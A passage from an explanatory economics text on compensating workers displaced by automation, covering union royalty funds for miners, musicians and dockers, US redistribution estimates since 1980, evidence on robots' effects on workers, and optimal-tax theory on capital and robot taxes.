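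The fund, which depended on royalties from machine-mined coal, still ran short of money. The number of retired miners grew, while output fell from its late-1940s peak as railways and households switched to oil and gas. Some small mines also stopped paying the royalty. In about 1960 the trustees cut the pension to $75 a month and ended medical cover for miners who had been out of work for more than a year, including many whom machines had replaced. They later withdrew cover from men working for companies that did not pay the royalty, and in the early 1960s the fund gave up its hospitals.

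The trustees also took companies to court. In *Mine Workers v. Pennington*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1965, they sought about $55,000 in royalties from a small partnership, Phillips Brothers Coal Company. The company answered that the union and the large operators had conspired against small mines. It alleged that the union had agreed not to resist mechanisation in return for higher wages and royalties, and had then demanded the same terms from companies that could not afford the machines. The court held that antitrust law could apply to such a bargain if the company proved it, and ordered a new trial, which the union won. Whether or not the allegation was true, a uniform levy was easier to bear for a company whose costs were falling.

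Inflation also reduced the value of the fund's income. Prices rose by about half between 1952 and 1971, so the unchanged 40-cent contribution lost about a third of its value. In 1971 a federal judge also found that the trustees had kept large sums in a union-owned bank without earning interest. From 1974 the union and the companies based part of the contributions on hours worked, so the fund's income again depended partly on employment, just before coal employment began another long decline.

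By the late 1980s many companies had gone bankrupt or left the industry, and no one was paying for their retired workers. Congress intervened several times:

- In 1992 it required companies that had signed earlier contracts to pay for retired miners' health care, including companies that no longer mined coal. For retirees whose employers had vanished, it used interest from a federal fund for restoring abandoned mines. Coal companies paid for that fund through another fee per ton.
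- In 2006 it added money from general taxation.
- In 2017 it extended the health guarantee to retirees of companies that had recently gone bankrupt.
- In 2019 it agreed to support the main pension plan too, and raised the limit on all these yearly payments to $750 million.

Supporters of the rescues said that the federal government had helped to make the original promise in 1946. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied in *Government Intervention in Coal Mining Seven Decades Ago* that taxpayers owed nothing because the agreement had made trustees responsible for running the funds. Congress sided with the miners and used general tax revenue to cover the shortfall in funds that had originally been financed by a levy on coal.

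### Records and containers

Musicians won a royalty before the miners did. Most cinemas had already dropped their orchestras after sound films arrived, and radio stations and bars were replacing live bands with records. In August 1942 James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, ordered his members to stop recording. Decca settled in 1943, and Columbia and RCA Victor in November 1944. The companies agreed to pay between a quarter of a cent and 5 cents per record, depending on its price, into a fund that hired musicians to give free public concerts.

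In 1947 Congress barred employers from paying into funds that a union alone controlled. After a second recording strike in 1948, the record companies and the musicians' union moved the royalty to a trust under an independent trustee. Unlike coal sales, record sales were growing, so the royalty brought in more money over time. But in the 1950s it came to only a few million dollars a year, which, divided equally among the union's more than 200,000 members, would have paid each for perhaps one evening's work.

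The levy also divided the union. Studio musicians in Los Angeles made the recordings that raised the money, and they objected when Petrillo sent payments they considered their own to the trust fund. In 1958 some of them founded a rival union. The fund survived but shrank as record sales fell after 2000. Displaced musicians never had a personal claim to support from it, because local unions decided whom to hire for its concerts.

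The dockworkers' agreements gave individuals much firmer rights. On the West Coast, Harry Bridges's longshoremen's union had long protected jobs with rules on the size of work gangs and the weight of each load. In 1960 it gave up many of those rules in return for about $5 million a year from shipping companies for five and a half years, regardless of the tonnage they handled. Fully registered dockers were promised no layoffs, a guaranteed weekly wage, and $7,920 when they retired at 65 after 25 years of work. Casual and partially registered workers received none of these benefits.

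Trade boomed during the Vietnam War, and the companies never had to draw on the wage guarantee. The economist Paul Hartman, who studied the agreement, concluded that the companies saved far more than they paid. The union negotiated larger retirement payments in 1966. After a 134-day strike in 1971–72, it won a charge of $1 a ton on certain containers that other workers had packed.

Dockers on the Atlantic coast, who belonged to a different union, won a royalty on goods in containers, which arbitrators in 1960 ordered shipping companies to pay. The rate was 35 cents a ton on conventional ships, 70 cents on partly converted ones and $1 on ships built for containers, so the charge rose with the amount of labour the ship saved. Of all these schemes, this came closest to a tax on labour-saving machinery. Dockers in New York also won a guaranteed annual income. From 1966 it promised eligible men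 pay for 1,600 hours a year whether or not there was work, and the union soon raised this to 2,080 hours, a full working year.

Container traffic then grew enormously while dock employment fell steeply, so royalties rose and fewer people shared them. The reverse combination had hurt the miners' fund. By 2011, the yearly royalty payment averaged $15,500 for each eligible docker, according to the employers' association. Only people who still had jobs on the docks shared in the gain, not warehouse workers, lorry drivers or people who had failed to get dock work.

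Shippers presumably passed much of the cost on in freight charges, as coal companies and record companies could in their prices. Containers cut the cost of loading a ship so sharply that customers could pay a small royalty and still save money, whereas coal customers could buy oil instead. Musicians, miners and dockers could win such levies only because they could shut down a whole industry, which few office or shop workers could do.

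### The automation commission of 1966

By the early 1960s, fear that machines would cause mass unemployment had spread beyond the docks and mines. In 1964 Congress created a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. President Lyndon Johnson appointed 14 members from universities, business and trade unions, including the economist Robert Solow, Thomas Watson Jr. of the computer company IBM, and Walter Reuther of the car workers' union.

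In its February 1966 report, the commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It thought unemployment had been high in the previous years mainly because total spending had grown too slowly, as Keynes's followers had argued since the 1930s. But it expected machines to keep destroying particular jobs, and thought society as a whole should help the people who lost them.

A 2023 article carried by Bunk, an American history website, lists the boldest proposals as a basic income for all families, free public education up to the fourteenth grade (two years beyond high school), and guaranteed full employment. "Basic income" is a loose term for the first proposal, since the commission wanted a floor under family income and asked Congress to examine a negative income tax, which pays money to families below a certain income. For example, if the floor were $3,000 a year and benefits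 fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, a family with no earnings would receive $3,000, one earning $2,000 would receive $2,000 in benefits, and one earning $6,000 would receive nothing. The payment would depend on income alone, so nobody would have to prove that a machine had taken their job.

The commission proposed public service jobs for people who could not find work, starting with about 500,000 jobs at a cost of $2 billion. Taxpayers in general would have paid for the programme, as they did for most European welfare spending. The commission did not propose a tax on machines.

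Unemployment fell from 5.0 per cent when Congress created the commission to 3.8 per cent when it reported, so the emergency seemed to have passed. The Bunk article says the proposals were shelved because of such economic changes and political caution.

Parts of the programme later returned in smaller forms. In 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed a minimum income of $1,600 a year for a family of four with no other income. The House of Representatives passed versions of the plan in 1970 and 1971, but the Senate never did. In 1972 Congress guaranteed a minimum income to people who were old, blind or disabled, and in 1975 it introduced a tax credit that paid cash to low earners with children. Congress also funded public service jobs during the 1970s but abolished them in the early 1980s. A 1978 law made full employment a national goal but did not guarantee jobs.

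Under a 1962 law, workers who lost their jobs to imports could apply for special federal payments, which Congress made much more generous in 1974. Workers who lost their jobs to machines could apply for a federal retraining course, but their only income support was the same temporary unemployment benefit as everyone else's.

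## How far taxes and transfers offset rising inequality since 1980

In the United States, pay began to grow more slowly than productivity in the 1970s. According to the Economic Policy Institute, output per hour grew by about 62 per cent between 1979 and 2020, while ordinary workers' hourly pay grew by about 18 per cent. Incomes before tax became much more unequal, so taxes and transfers had more inequality to offset than in the post-war decades.

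Part of the gap comes from how the institute measures it. Its pay series leaves out managers and many professionals, whose pay rose fastest. The institute also adjusts pay for consumer prices but output for the prices of everything the economy produces, the same mismatch that Crafts found in comparisons for industrial Britain. Consumer prices rose faster, partly because output includes computers and other equipment that became much cheaper. In 2008 the economist Martin Feldstein argued that average pay, including benefits, had kept up with productivity when both were adjusted using the same price index. His claim and the institute's can both be true, because executives' bonuses can raise the average while a typical worker's pay barely moves.

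Most of the fall in the labour share came after 2000, but pay gaps between workers were already widening quickly in the 1980s. A shift of income from workers to owners therefore cannot explain the early rise in inequality, which took place mainly among workers.

Statisticians also have to decide how much of a self-employed person's income counts as pay. A plumber's income, for example, comes from both her work and her van. The official American method assumed that the self-employed earned the same hourly wage as employees, and Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, attributed about a third of the published fall in the labour share to that procedure. Software and computers wear out or become obsolete quickly, so firms must spend more of their revenue on replacing them. The usual measure of the labour share counts that spending as income from capital, although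 it doesn't make owners richer.

### How much of the wage gap came from automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) attributed between 50 and 70 per cent of the change in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016 to automation. They divided workers into 500 groups by age, sex, education, race and place of birth, and estimated how much work each group had lost to machines:

task displacement = sum over industries of (share of the group's wages earned in the industry × the group's concentration in routine jobs there × percentage fall in the industry's labour share)

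A group's concentration in routine jobs is measured relative to the average worker in the same industry. Suppose that men without degrees earn 60 per cent of their wages in car making and the rest in industries that have not automated. Automation cuts the labour share in car making by 20 per cent, and these men are 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs as the average car worker. Their displacement is 0.6 × 1.5 × 20, or 18 per cent. Graduates who earn 10 per cent of their wages in car making and are half as concentrated in routine jobs as the average car worker have a displacement of 1 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that wages grew much more slowly, or fell, in the groups with the highest displacement.

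The weakest part of this method is its use of the labour share to detect automation, since an industry's labour share can also fall when firms gain market power or move work abroad. Acemoglu and Restrepo's result held when they counted only the part of the fall that they could link to automation, and when they allowed for changes in firms' markups, the gap between prices and costs. But workers in routine jobs often belonged to unions and competed with imports too, so it is hard to separate the effect of machines from other causes. The estimate also compares the average wages of groups, so it doesn't measure gaps within a group, such as the one between most graduates and those who reached the richest 1 per cent.

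Other economists give more weight to trade, market power or weaker unions. Chinese imports grew rapidly after 1990 and forced many American factories to close. The share of private-sector workers in unions fell from about a fifth in 1980 to about 6 per cent in 2019. These causes also interact, so the shares that different studies assign to each cannot simply be added up. For example, the coal miners' union won a royalty as the mines mechanised, whereas a non-union plant that installed new machines forty years later owed its workers nothing extra.

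In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation can also widen wage gaps a great deal while raising productivity only modestly. If that happened, some workers lost a lot, and the economy gained relatively little output from which to compensate them.

### Three accounts of American incomes

Three research groups have estimated how American incomes changed before and after taxes and transfers. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress, publishes regular estimates. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman published theirs in 2018, and Gerald Auten and David Splinter published a rival set in 2024. *How Much Does U.S. Fiscal System Redistribute?* (Coleman and Weisbach, 2024) compares all three sets of estimates.

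All three use data beyond tax returns, which miss a growing part of poorer people's income, such as employer health insurance. The table shows how much this matters.

| Growth in average real income before tax, 1979–2014 (%) | Everyone | Poorer half | Next 40% | Richest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income on tax returns | 43.7 | −26.0 | 25.1 | 113.6 |
| All income: Piketty, Saez and Zucman | 55.9 | 0.5 | 42.0 | 107.2 |
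| All income: Auten and Splinter | 75.6 | 29.7 | 67.5 | 116.4 |

The last two rows start from the same national income, but one shows the poorer half's income stagnating and the other shows it rising by almost 30 per cent. Much of the difference arises because Piketty, Saez and Zucman divide income among adults, while Auten and Splinter divide it among everyone, including children. Families became smaller after 1979, so the same income supported fewer people. Coleman and Weisbach calculate that the choice of whom to count explains about 80 per cent of the difference in overall growth. It probably also explains much of the difference for the poorer half, whose families shrank more.

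The accounts also differ in several other ways.

| | CBO | Piketty, Saez and Zucman | Auten and Splinter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income hidden from the tax authorities | Left out | Assigned in proportion to reported income | Assigned using evidence from tax audits |
| Social Security pensions | Transfers | Income before transfers | Transfers |
| Corporate tax | Three-quarters on owners, a quarter on workers | All on owners | Three-quarters on owners, a quarter on workers |
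| Unit | Household | Adult | Person |

The largest disagreement about the incomes of the richest 1 per cent is over income hidden from the tax authorities, because nobody can observe who received it. If researchers assign hidden business profits in proportion to reported ones, most of the money goes to people who already report high incomes. Audits find many evaders who reported little, so Auten and Splinter assign more of the hidden profits to people lower down the income distribution. Their method will understate top incomes if auditors tend to miss the more elaborate schemes of very rich people.

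Researchers must also decide who benefits from roads and defence, and who will pay for government borrowing. Piketty, Saez and Zucman assign the cost of deficits to people who receive transfers, assuming that Congress will one day cut benefits rather than raise taxes. Auten and Splinter assign it partly according to current taxes and partly in equal amounts per person. Coleman and Weisbach call both choices guesses and leave deficits and general public services out of their comparison.

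### More redistribution, by all three accounts

To compare the accounts, Coleman and Weisbach calculate what share of its income each group loses to the government or gains from it:

tax-and-transfer rate = (income before taxes and transfers − income after them) / income before them

A negative rate means a group receives more than it pays. For the poorer half of Americans in 2019, the rate was −24.4 per cent on Piketty, Saez and Zucman's figures and −45.6 per cent on Auten and Splinter's.

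Pensions explain part of this gap. Suppose a retired woman receives $10,000 from savings and $20,000 from Social Security, and pays no tax. Auten and Splinter treat her pension as a payment from today's taxpayers, so they would count her income as $10,000 before transfers and $30,000 after, a net tax rate of −200 per cent. Piketty, Saez and Zucman treat it as a return on the contributions she once paid, so they would count $30,000 both before and after, a rate of zero.

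Despite such differences, all three accounts show that redistribution has grown since the 1960s or, in the CBO's case, since its data begin. Net payments to poorer Americans rose far more than tax rates changed for anyone else. Most other studies published since 2012 agree, although Coleman and Weisbach considered only those that covered both taxes and transfers across the whole range of incomes. They excluded a well-known 2019 study in which Saez and Zucman argue that the very richest Americans pay a smaller share of their income in tax than people well below them. Coleman and Weisbach objected that the study assigned some taxes to whoever sent the money to the government and others to whoever economists think bears them. The dispute about taxes at the very top is therefore still open.

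Health care accounts for much of the increase. The CBO says transfers to the poorest fifth rose mainly because of Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, and a related programme for children. Researchers usually count Medicaid coverage as income equal to its cost to the government, but patients cannot spend that money on rent, and some of it may benefit hospitals and doctors through higher prices. When Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante left out health benefits and elderly households, they found no change in redistribution between the early 1980s and the mid-2010s. Redistribution did grow, but for people of working age much of the growth was in medical care rather than money.

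### Whether it was enough

In Auten and Splinter's figures, taxes and transfers appear to have fully offset the rise in inequality. Between 1966 and 2019, income before tax rose to 1.68 times its starting level for the poorest fifth, 2.20 times for the middle fifth and almost 3 times for the richest 1 per cent. After taxes and transfers, income rose to just under 2.5 times its starting level for all three groups.

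That equality depends on the starting year. From 1980, after-tax income rose to less than 1.5 times its starting level for the poorest fifth, but to between 2.25 and 2.5 times for the richest 1 per cent. Coleman and Weisbach note that the after-tax incomes of the richest had stagnated until 1982, so starting in 1980 measures their later growth from a low base. But 1980 is also roughly when pay gaps between workers began to widen quickly. While inequality was rising, taxes and transfers offset only part of the growing gap between the top and the bottom.

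A study by Elwell, Corinth and Burkhauser, which Coleman and Weisbach summarise, gives a more favourable result over a longer period. From 1959 to 2016, the Gini coefficient rose from 41.1 to 50.2 for incomes before taxes and transfers, but fell from 35.0 to 34.1 for incomes after them. On these figures, taxes and transfers offset the whole increase in inequality. However, the study counts the value of health benefits and starts before Medicare and Medicaid existed.

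Redistribution can also grow without any decision by lawmakers. Auten and Splinter estimate that transfers rose from 5.2 per cent of national income in 1966 to 15.3 per cent in 2019. Transfers to the poorest fifth, however, peaked at 5.7 per cent in 1975 and then fell to 4.7 per cent. Most of the later growth went to the middle three-fifths, and even the richest fifth's transfers rose, from 0.8 per cent of national income in 1975 to 1.7 per cent.

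The poorest fifth still came to depend more on transfers, because its earnings grew so slowly. Suppose that national income doubles from $1,000 to $2,000 while the poorest group's earnings stay at $100 and its transfers rise from $60 to $90. Transfers to the group fall from 6 to 4.5 per cent of national income but rise from 60 to 90 per cent of its earnings, so redistribution increases as measured by the tax-and-transfer rate.

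### Did governments retreat?

Lindert writes in the summary of his 2017 paper that the rise in inequality since the 1970s "owes nothing to any retreat from progressive government spending", though in the text he says only that it "may owe nothing" to a shift in redistribution towards the rich. He relies partly on an OECD comparison of 14 countries between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s. Redistribution increased in all of them except Britain, Israel and the Netherlands. Nearly all the increase came before the mid-1990s, when several countries were in recession and more people were claiming benefits. Sweden retreated slightly after the 1980s, but from a very high level.

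Lindert's claim leaves out any effect of taxes on what people earn before tax. At a top rate of 70 per cent, an executive keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar and has less reason to press for a larger bonus. Scheve and Stasavage found that high top rates preceded falls in inequality. Cuts to top rates after 1980 may therefore have widened gaps in pre-tax income.

Pensions took a growing share of social spending in most countries, and they redistribute less from rich to poor than most other benefits. Lindert criticises this as a missed chance to invest in children and working-age adults, which he thinks would have narrowed income gaps and raised growth.

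### Europe and the rest of the world

Inequality also rose in most of Europe after 1980, but much less than in the United States. *Why Is Europe More Equal than the United States?* (Blanchet, Chancel and Gethin, 2022), which covers 26 European countries from 1980 to 2017, finds that Europe was more equal because its incomes were already more equal before taxes and transfers. Once consumption taxes and public services such as health care were counted, the United States redistributed a larger share of national income to low earners than any European country did.

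That finding needs qualifying, because the researchers count public pensions and unemployment benefits as income before tax, as Piketty, Saez and Zucman do with American pensions. Europe's pensions are very large, so part of what most people call the welfare state appears as more equal income before tax. American health care is also unusually expensive, which makes Medicaid look more generous than a cheaper European system that treats the same illnesses. Even so, European taxes fall heavily on consumption, as Lindert's work on the welfare state would suggest, which reduces poorer Europeans' net gain.

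The pattern extends well beyond rich countries. In *Government Redistribution and Development*, Fisher-Post and Gethin (2023) estimated taxes and transfers in 151 countries from 1980 to 2019. In the average country, taxes and transfers reduced the ratio of the richest tenth's average income to the poorer half's by about 10 per cent in 1980 and 20 per cent in 2019. In Europe and the United States, the reduction was over 30 per cent by 2019. Redistribution stagnated in Africa and eastern Europe.

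Transfers accounted for almost all of the reduction in inequality. Taxes alone reduced it by about 2 per cent in the average country, because poor households paid roughly the same share of their income in tax as rich ones once consumption taxes were included.

Most of these countries have no detailed tax records, so Fisher-Post and Gethin modelled who paid the taxes. For example, they assigned corporate taxes using patterns of share ownership in only three countries: the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. They checked the method against detailed studies of 45 countries. They estimate that differences in income before tax explain about 80 per cent of the differences in inequality between countries, and taxes and transfers only 20 per cent. But countries that redistribute more also have more equal incomes before tax. Public schooling could explain that link, or equal societies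 may be more willing to redistribute.

### The tax burden moved towards labour

While transfers grew, governments came to rely more on taxing work. Bachas, Fisher-Post and colleagues (2022), in *Globalization and Factor Income Taxation*, estimated effective tax rates, meaning taxes actually paid as a share of the income taxed, in about 150 countries since 1965. Their method assigns corporate, property and wealth taxes to capital and social contributions to labour. It divides personal income tax between the two and leaves out consumption taxes:

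effective tax rate on capital = taxes on capital income and wealth / total capital income

Worldwide, the tax rate on labour has risen by about 10 percentage points since the 1960s and the rate on capital has fallen by about 5, so the two have converged. The rate on capital fell in rich countries, from nearly 40 per cent in the post-war decades to about 30 per cent. In poorer countries it has risen since the 1990s, though from a low level. Researchers link this rise to trade, which moved business into larger companies that officials could tax more easily.

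The convergence of tax rates on labour and capital reduces what a government gains when income moves from workers to owners. If it taxes labour at 30 per cent and capital at 40 per cent, every $100 that moves raises an extra $10. If both rates are 30 per cent, the shift raises no extra money with which to compensate the workers.

These rates classify taxes by legal category rather than by who ultimately bears them, and social contributions partly buy the contributor's own pension. The averages also combine houses, shares and factories, which can obscure the fact that governments have often taxed machines and software much more lightly than other capital.

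### What displaced workers received

Total redistribution can rise without more help reaching the people whom machines replaced, and none of these accounts identifies those people. To measure how far they were compensated, researchers have to follow particular workers or places.

In *What happens to workers at firms that automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) studied Dutch firms whose spending on automation jumped in one year to more than three times its usual level. They compared established workers at these firms with similar workers at firms that automated later. Over five years, the workers at the automating firms lost an average of 9 per cent of one year's earnings. That average includes people who kept their jobs, so those who left and struggled to find work must have lost far more. The loss came from days without work, as daily pay hardly changed. Spending on computers had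 no such effect.

Benefits replaced little of this loss. An earlier draft by Bessen and colleagues put the five-year loss slightly higher, at about €4,000, and found that unemployment, disability and welfare payments replaced about €600 of it, or 15 per cent, almost all through unemployment insurance. The calculation omits early-retirement pensions and income from self-employment, both of which became slightly more common, so the full share was probably somewhat higher. But the Netherlands paid unemployment benefit for up to 38 months at the time, whereas most American states normally stop after 26 weeks.

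The best-known evidence on industrial robots in the United States comes from a 2020 study by Acemoglu and Restrepo. They compared local labour markets that had specialised in different industries, and used the spread of robots in Europe to predict which American industries would adopt them. Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers reduced a local area's employment rate by about 0.4 percentage points and its wages by about 0.8 per cent, relative to other areas. About three-quarters of the people who lost work stopped looking for it. More residents drew retirement, disability and other government benefits. Income other than wages did not detectably change, perhaps because the owners of the firms that gained from robots lived elsewhere.

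More generous benefits seem to have reduced the damage. A working paper from the International Monetary Fund, *Strengthening Social Protection to Pave the Way for Technological Innovation* (2024), applied the same approach to 2000–2007. Robots reduced wages less where unemployment insurance was more generous, especially for workers without a degree. One plausible reason is that people receiving benefits can wait for a better job. Poverty also rose slightly in places with many robots, but less where social assistance was higher. These local effects on wages and poverty do not show how much of an individual's lost pay the benefits replaced.

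Later evidence suggests that robots can also reduce applications for benefits. Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, examined confidential records of applications for federal disability insurance between 2004 and 2016. One more robot per thousand workers reduced applications by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents, with the largest fall among people aged 55 to 64. Employment in the affected areas did not fall over the period, and it rose in that older group. Robots may have taken over heavy work that injured people, or kept open plants that would otherwise have closed.

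Altindag and colleagues estimate that Americans filed about 35,000 fewer applications a year, which reduced the government's expected future costs by about $3.4 billion, or $17,000 per robot. They do not claim that robots displaced nobody, since total applications can fall even when some people who lose their jobs apply. The estimate also depends largely on the car industry, which installed 81 per cent of the new robots, so other changes in car-making towns could have affected it. The result held when the researchers tested for several such changes.

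Germany offers another example of harm that benefits could not easily have relieved. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found that robots eliminated manufacturing jobs, but that new service jobs fully offset the loss. Established factory workers often moved to new tasks in the same plant. Most of the harm fell on young people entering the labour market, who found fewer factory jobs open to them. Unemployment benefits based on past work would do little for them, because they had not lost a job.

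Automation can also weaken local public services. *Industrial automation and local public goods* (Spreen, Wang and Yang, 2025) found that US state and local governments more exposed to automation collected less revenue per person and spent less. Most of the cuts fell on schools, mainly because states gave them less money, and pupils' test scores also fell.

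## What economic theory says about taxing capital and machines

In rich countries, tax rates on labour have risen since the 1960s while rates on capital have fallen. This shift is consistent with the best-known results in tax theory, from the 1970s and 1980s, which imply that governments should not tax machines or, in the long run, income from capital. Both conclusions depend on strong assumptions, and most recent arguments for taxing robots or AI begin by dropping one of those assumptions.

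### Taxing what people buy rather than what firms use

In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved the production efficiency theorem. Under its conditions, a government should tax what people earn and consume, but not the inputs that firms use, such as steel, software and machines. This holds even when the government needs a lot of money and every available tax discourages something useful.

Suppose a firm can make a chair by hand for $100 or by machine for $90. A 20 per cent tax on the machine method raises its cost to $108, so the firm makes the chair by hand. The government collects nothing, and each chair uses $10 more of the economy's resources. A 10 per cent tax on finished chairs instead raises $9 per chair. The firm keeps using the machine, and the buyer pays $99, which is less than the $100 for a handmade chair under the machine tax.

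The machine tax does protect people who make chairs by hand. But Diamond and Mirrlees assumed that the government could tax every good and every kind of labour at its own rate, so it could help chair-makers more cheaply by, for example, taxing their wages less than engineers'. *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (Thuemmel, 2018) sets out this condition and argues that real governments do not meet it, since income tax depends on how much people earn and not on their occupation. The theorem also requires that firms earn no more than the normal return, or that the government taxes away anything above it.

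### Why a tax on saving compounds

Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that a government with a flexible income tax usually gains nothing by taxing some goods more than others. Their main condition is that people's choice between goods does not depend on how much they work. Korinek and Lockwood explain in *Public finance in the age of AI* (2026) that the same reasoning applies to saving, because spending now and spending next year count as two different goods, and a tax on the normal return to capital makes the later one more expensive.

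This distortion grows with time. The table shows the growth of $100 of savings that earn 5 per cent a year, with and without a 30 per cent tax on the return. The last column gives the sales tax that would reduce the saver's purchases by the same amount.

| Years until the saver spends the money | Without tax | With tax | Equivalent sales tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $105 | $103.50 | 1.4% |
| 10 | $163 | $141 | 15% |
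| 20 | $265 | $199 | 33% |
| 40 | $704 | $396 | 78% |

Kenneth Judd in 1985 and Christophe Chamley in 1986 concluded that the best long-run tax on capital income is zero. In their models, savers plan for an endless future and keep saving until their return after tax equals the rate at which they discount the future. A permanent tax therefore shrinks the amount of capital until its return before tax has risen enough to cover the tax, leaving the return after tax unchanged in the long run.

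Workers then lose because they have less equipment to work with. Suppose an economy has an output of 100, with two-thirds going to workers and a third to owners of capital. Under a standard production formula that keeps those shares constant and leaves out wear and tear, a 30 per cent tax on capital income eventually reduces the capital stock by 41 per cent and output to 84. Wages fall from 67 to 56. The tax raises about 8, so even if workers receive all of it, they end up with 64. Judd's most surprising finding was that even a government that cared only about workers should eventually stop taxing capital.

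But the capital takes time to shrink. In the first year of the same example, the tax raises 10 and wages are still 67, so workers have 77. They gain for some time before they lose, so the case against the tax depends on how quickly savers respond.

In *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* (2020), Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning re-examined the same models and found that they do not generally imply a zero tax. The original proofs had assumed that the economy would settle into a suitable steady state under the best policy. Whether it does depends on how people react when they expect a lower return. They may save less because saving pays less, or save more because they need a larger fund to reach the same income.

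In Judd's model, the best tax stays positive forever if the urge to save more is stronger. If the urge to save less is stronger, the best tax falls to zero, but possibly only after centuries of high rates. Chamley's model puts a ceiling on the tax rate, and the best rate may stay at that ceiling permanently. Straub and Werning also argue that, although a tax on capital is equivalent to a growing tax on later spending, this is not by itself a good reason to leave capital untaxed.

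Many economists never accepted the zero tax as practical advice. Korinek and Lockwood mostly support exempting the normal return, but they note that Diamond himself argued for taxing capital income in a 2011 article with Emmanuel Saez, and that he and Saez did not recommend that exemption.

### Normal returns and rents

These arguments concern the normal return. Profit above it is called economic rent and may come from a patent, a monopoly or a scarce piece of land. A tax on economic rent need not deter investment, because the owner would have invested for a smaller profit.

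A cash-flow tax is one way to tax rent alone. A firm deducts the whole cost of a machine in the year it buys it (known as expensing) and later pays tax on everything the machine earns. The firm cannot deduct interest. The table compares this with an ordinary profits tax, using two machines that each last a year. Investors require a return of 5 per cent, so the first machine is only just worth buying.

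| | Marginal machine | Very profitable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100 | $100 |
| Receipts a year later | $105 | $125 |
| Return after a 30% tax on ordinary profit | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Cost to the owner after a 30% cash-flow deduction | $70 | $70 |
| Receipts after a 30% cash-flow tax | $73.50 | $87.50 |
| Return on the owner's $70 | 5% | 25% |

The ordinary tax stops the firm from buying the marginal machine, but the cash-flow tax does not. Under the cash-flow tax, the government in effect becomes a partner that pays 30 per cent of the cost and takes 30 per cent of the receipts. Its $30 share in the marginal machine brings in $31.50, which is the $30 back plus the normal return. Its share in the profitable machine brings in $37.50, and the extra $6 is 30 per cent of that machine's $20 of rent.

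The ban on deducting interest stops the tax system from subsidising wasteful purchases. Without it, the firm could borrow its $70 at 5 per cent, deduct the interest, and break even on a machine that returned only 3.5 per cent.

Korinek and Lockwood point out two other difficulties. The government must treat losses like gains, so a new company with no profits would need a cheque for its $30. High returns may also be a reward for risk. A company that earns 25 per cent on one AI model may have lost money on several others, and a tax that ignored those failures would discourage further attempts.

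The revenue from a tax on rent depends on how much rent there is. Nordhaus's estimate implies that there was very little in post-war America, but a few dominant AI companies could earn far more.

### Why some models favour a small robot tax

The case for leaving machines untaxed weakens when the government cannot tell who needs help. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) study an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government can observe each person's income but not their occupation or hours.

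Suppose an analyst earns $60 an hour and a machine operator $20, and the government wants to pay a top-up to people who earn $30,000 a year. The operator works 1,500 hours to earn that much. The analyst could earn it in 500 hours, collect the top-up and take the rest of the year off. A generous top-up would tempt many analysts to do so.

A robot tax makes this less tempting by narrowing the wage gap. If the analyst's wage falls to $55 an hour and the operator's rises to $22, the analyst needs 545 hours to earn $30,000, and the operator 1,364. The government can then give operators more help before analysts start cutting their hours to claim it. The drawback is that production becomes less efficient, because firms use fewer robots than they otherwise would.

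In the 2020 revision of their paper, Rebelo and colleagues find that a robot tax should be temporary. People in their model choose an occupation when they are young and cannot change it later. The tax helps older routine workers, who made their choice before robots became cheap. Young people can still choose non-routine work, and the government wants to preserve their incentive to do so. The best tax therefore falls to zero once the older workers retire. A promise to end the tax would be difficult to keep, because each later government would want to help the routine workers of its own time.

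Bill Gates proposed a robot tax for a different reason, to replace the tax revenue lost when routine jobs disappear. In this model, automation raises total tax revenue, so there is no overall loss to replace.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, accept the same reason for a tax but rely less on specific assumptions about how robots and people work together. Their formula depends mainly on how much robots change wages at each level of the wage distribution, which researchers can estimate. They also adjust the income tax so that nobody's relative position changes, then ask whether a robot tax would leave resources to spare. This lets them estimate an efficient tax without deciding how much inequality a society should accept.

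Costinot and Werning's April 2022 draft put the best tax on robots between 3.78 and 6.42 per cent. The published range is lower, at 1 to 3.7 per cent of a robot's value, according to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology article *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). They also show that the best tax may fall as robots spread, even while inequality rises. The tax depends on how much one more robot widens wage gaps, and that effect may shrink when there are already many robots.

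Thuemmel divides workers into three groups instead of two. Routine workers tend to earn more than cleaners and less than managers. Taxing robots raises routine workers' pay, which narrows the gap with managers but widens the gap with cleaners, so the best policy could be a tax or a subsidy. Using American data, the 2018 version of the paper finds that a small tax is best. The tax is even smaller if people can change occupation, because some non-routine workers move into routine jobs and hold down the pay there. The benefit is worth $21 per person a year if workers can't change occupation and $9 if they can.

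The published version, Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023), instead finds that it is optimal to subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them once they become cheaper. But adjusting the income tax achieves most of the possible gain, and taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, give a reason to tax automation even if reducing inequality is not a goal. Displaced workers in their model take time to find new occupations and cannot borrow enough to cover their expenses in the meantime. A worker who has run out of savings might give up $1,300 next year to have $1,000 now. Firms discount future profits at the market interest rate, perhaps 5 per cent, and ignore her more urgent need for money, so they automate too quickly.

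Under the best policy, automation takes 22 years to get halfway to its final level, compared with 16 years without a tax. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 per cent of their consumption. Other workers lose 0.19 per cent and later generations lose 0.08 per cent, but overall welfare rises by 0.20 per cent. This argument for the tax would not hold if the government could give displaced workers enough money at the right time. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that a wage supplement would have to be worth about $20,000 to the average worker in an automated occupation to help as much as the tax.

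| Model | What makes a tax useful | Best tax | What happens later |
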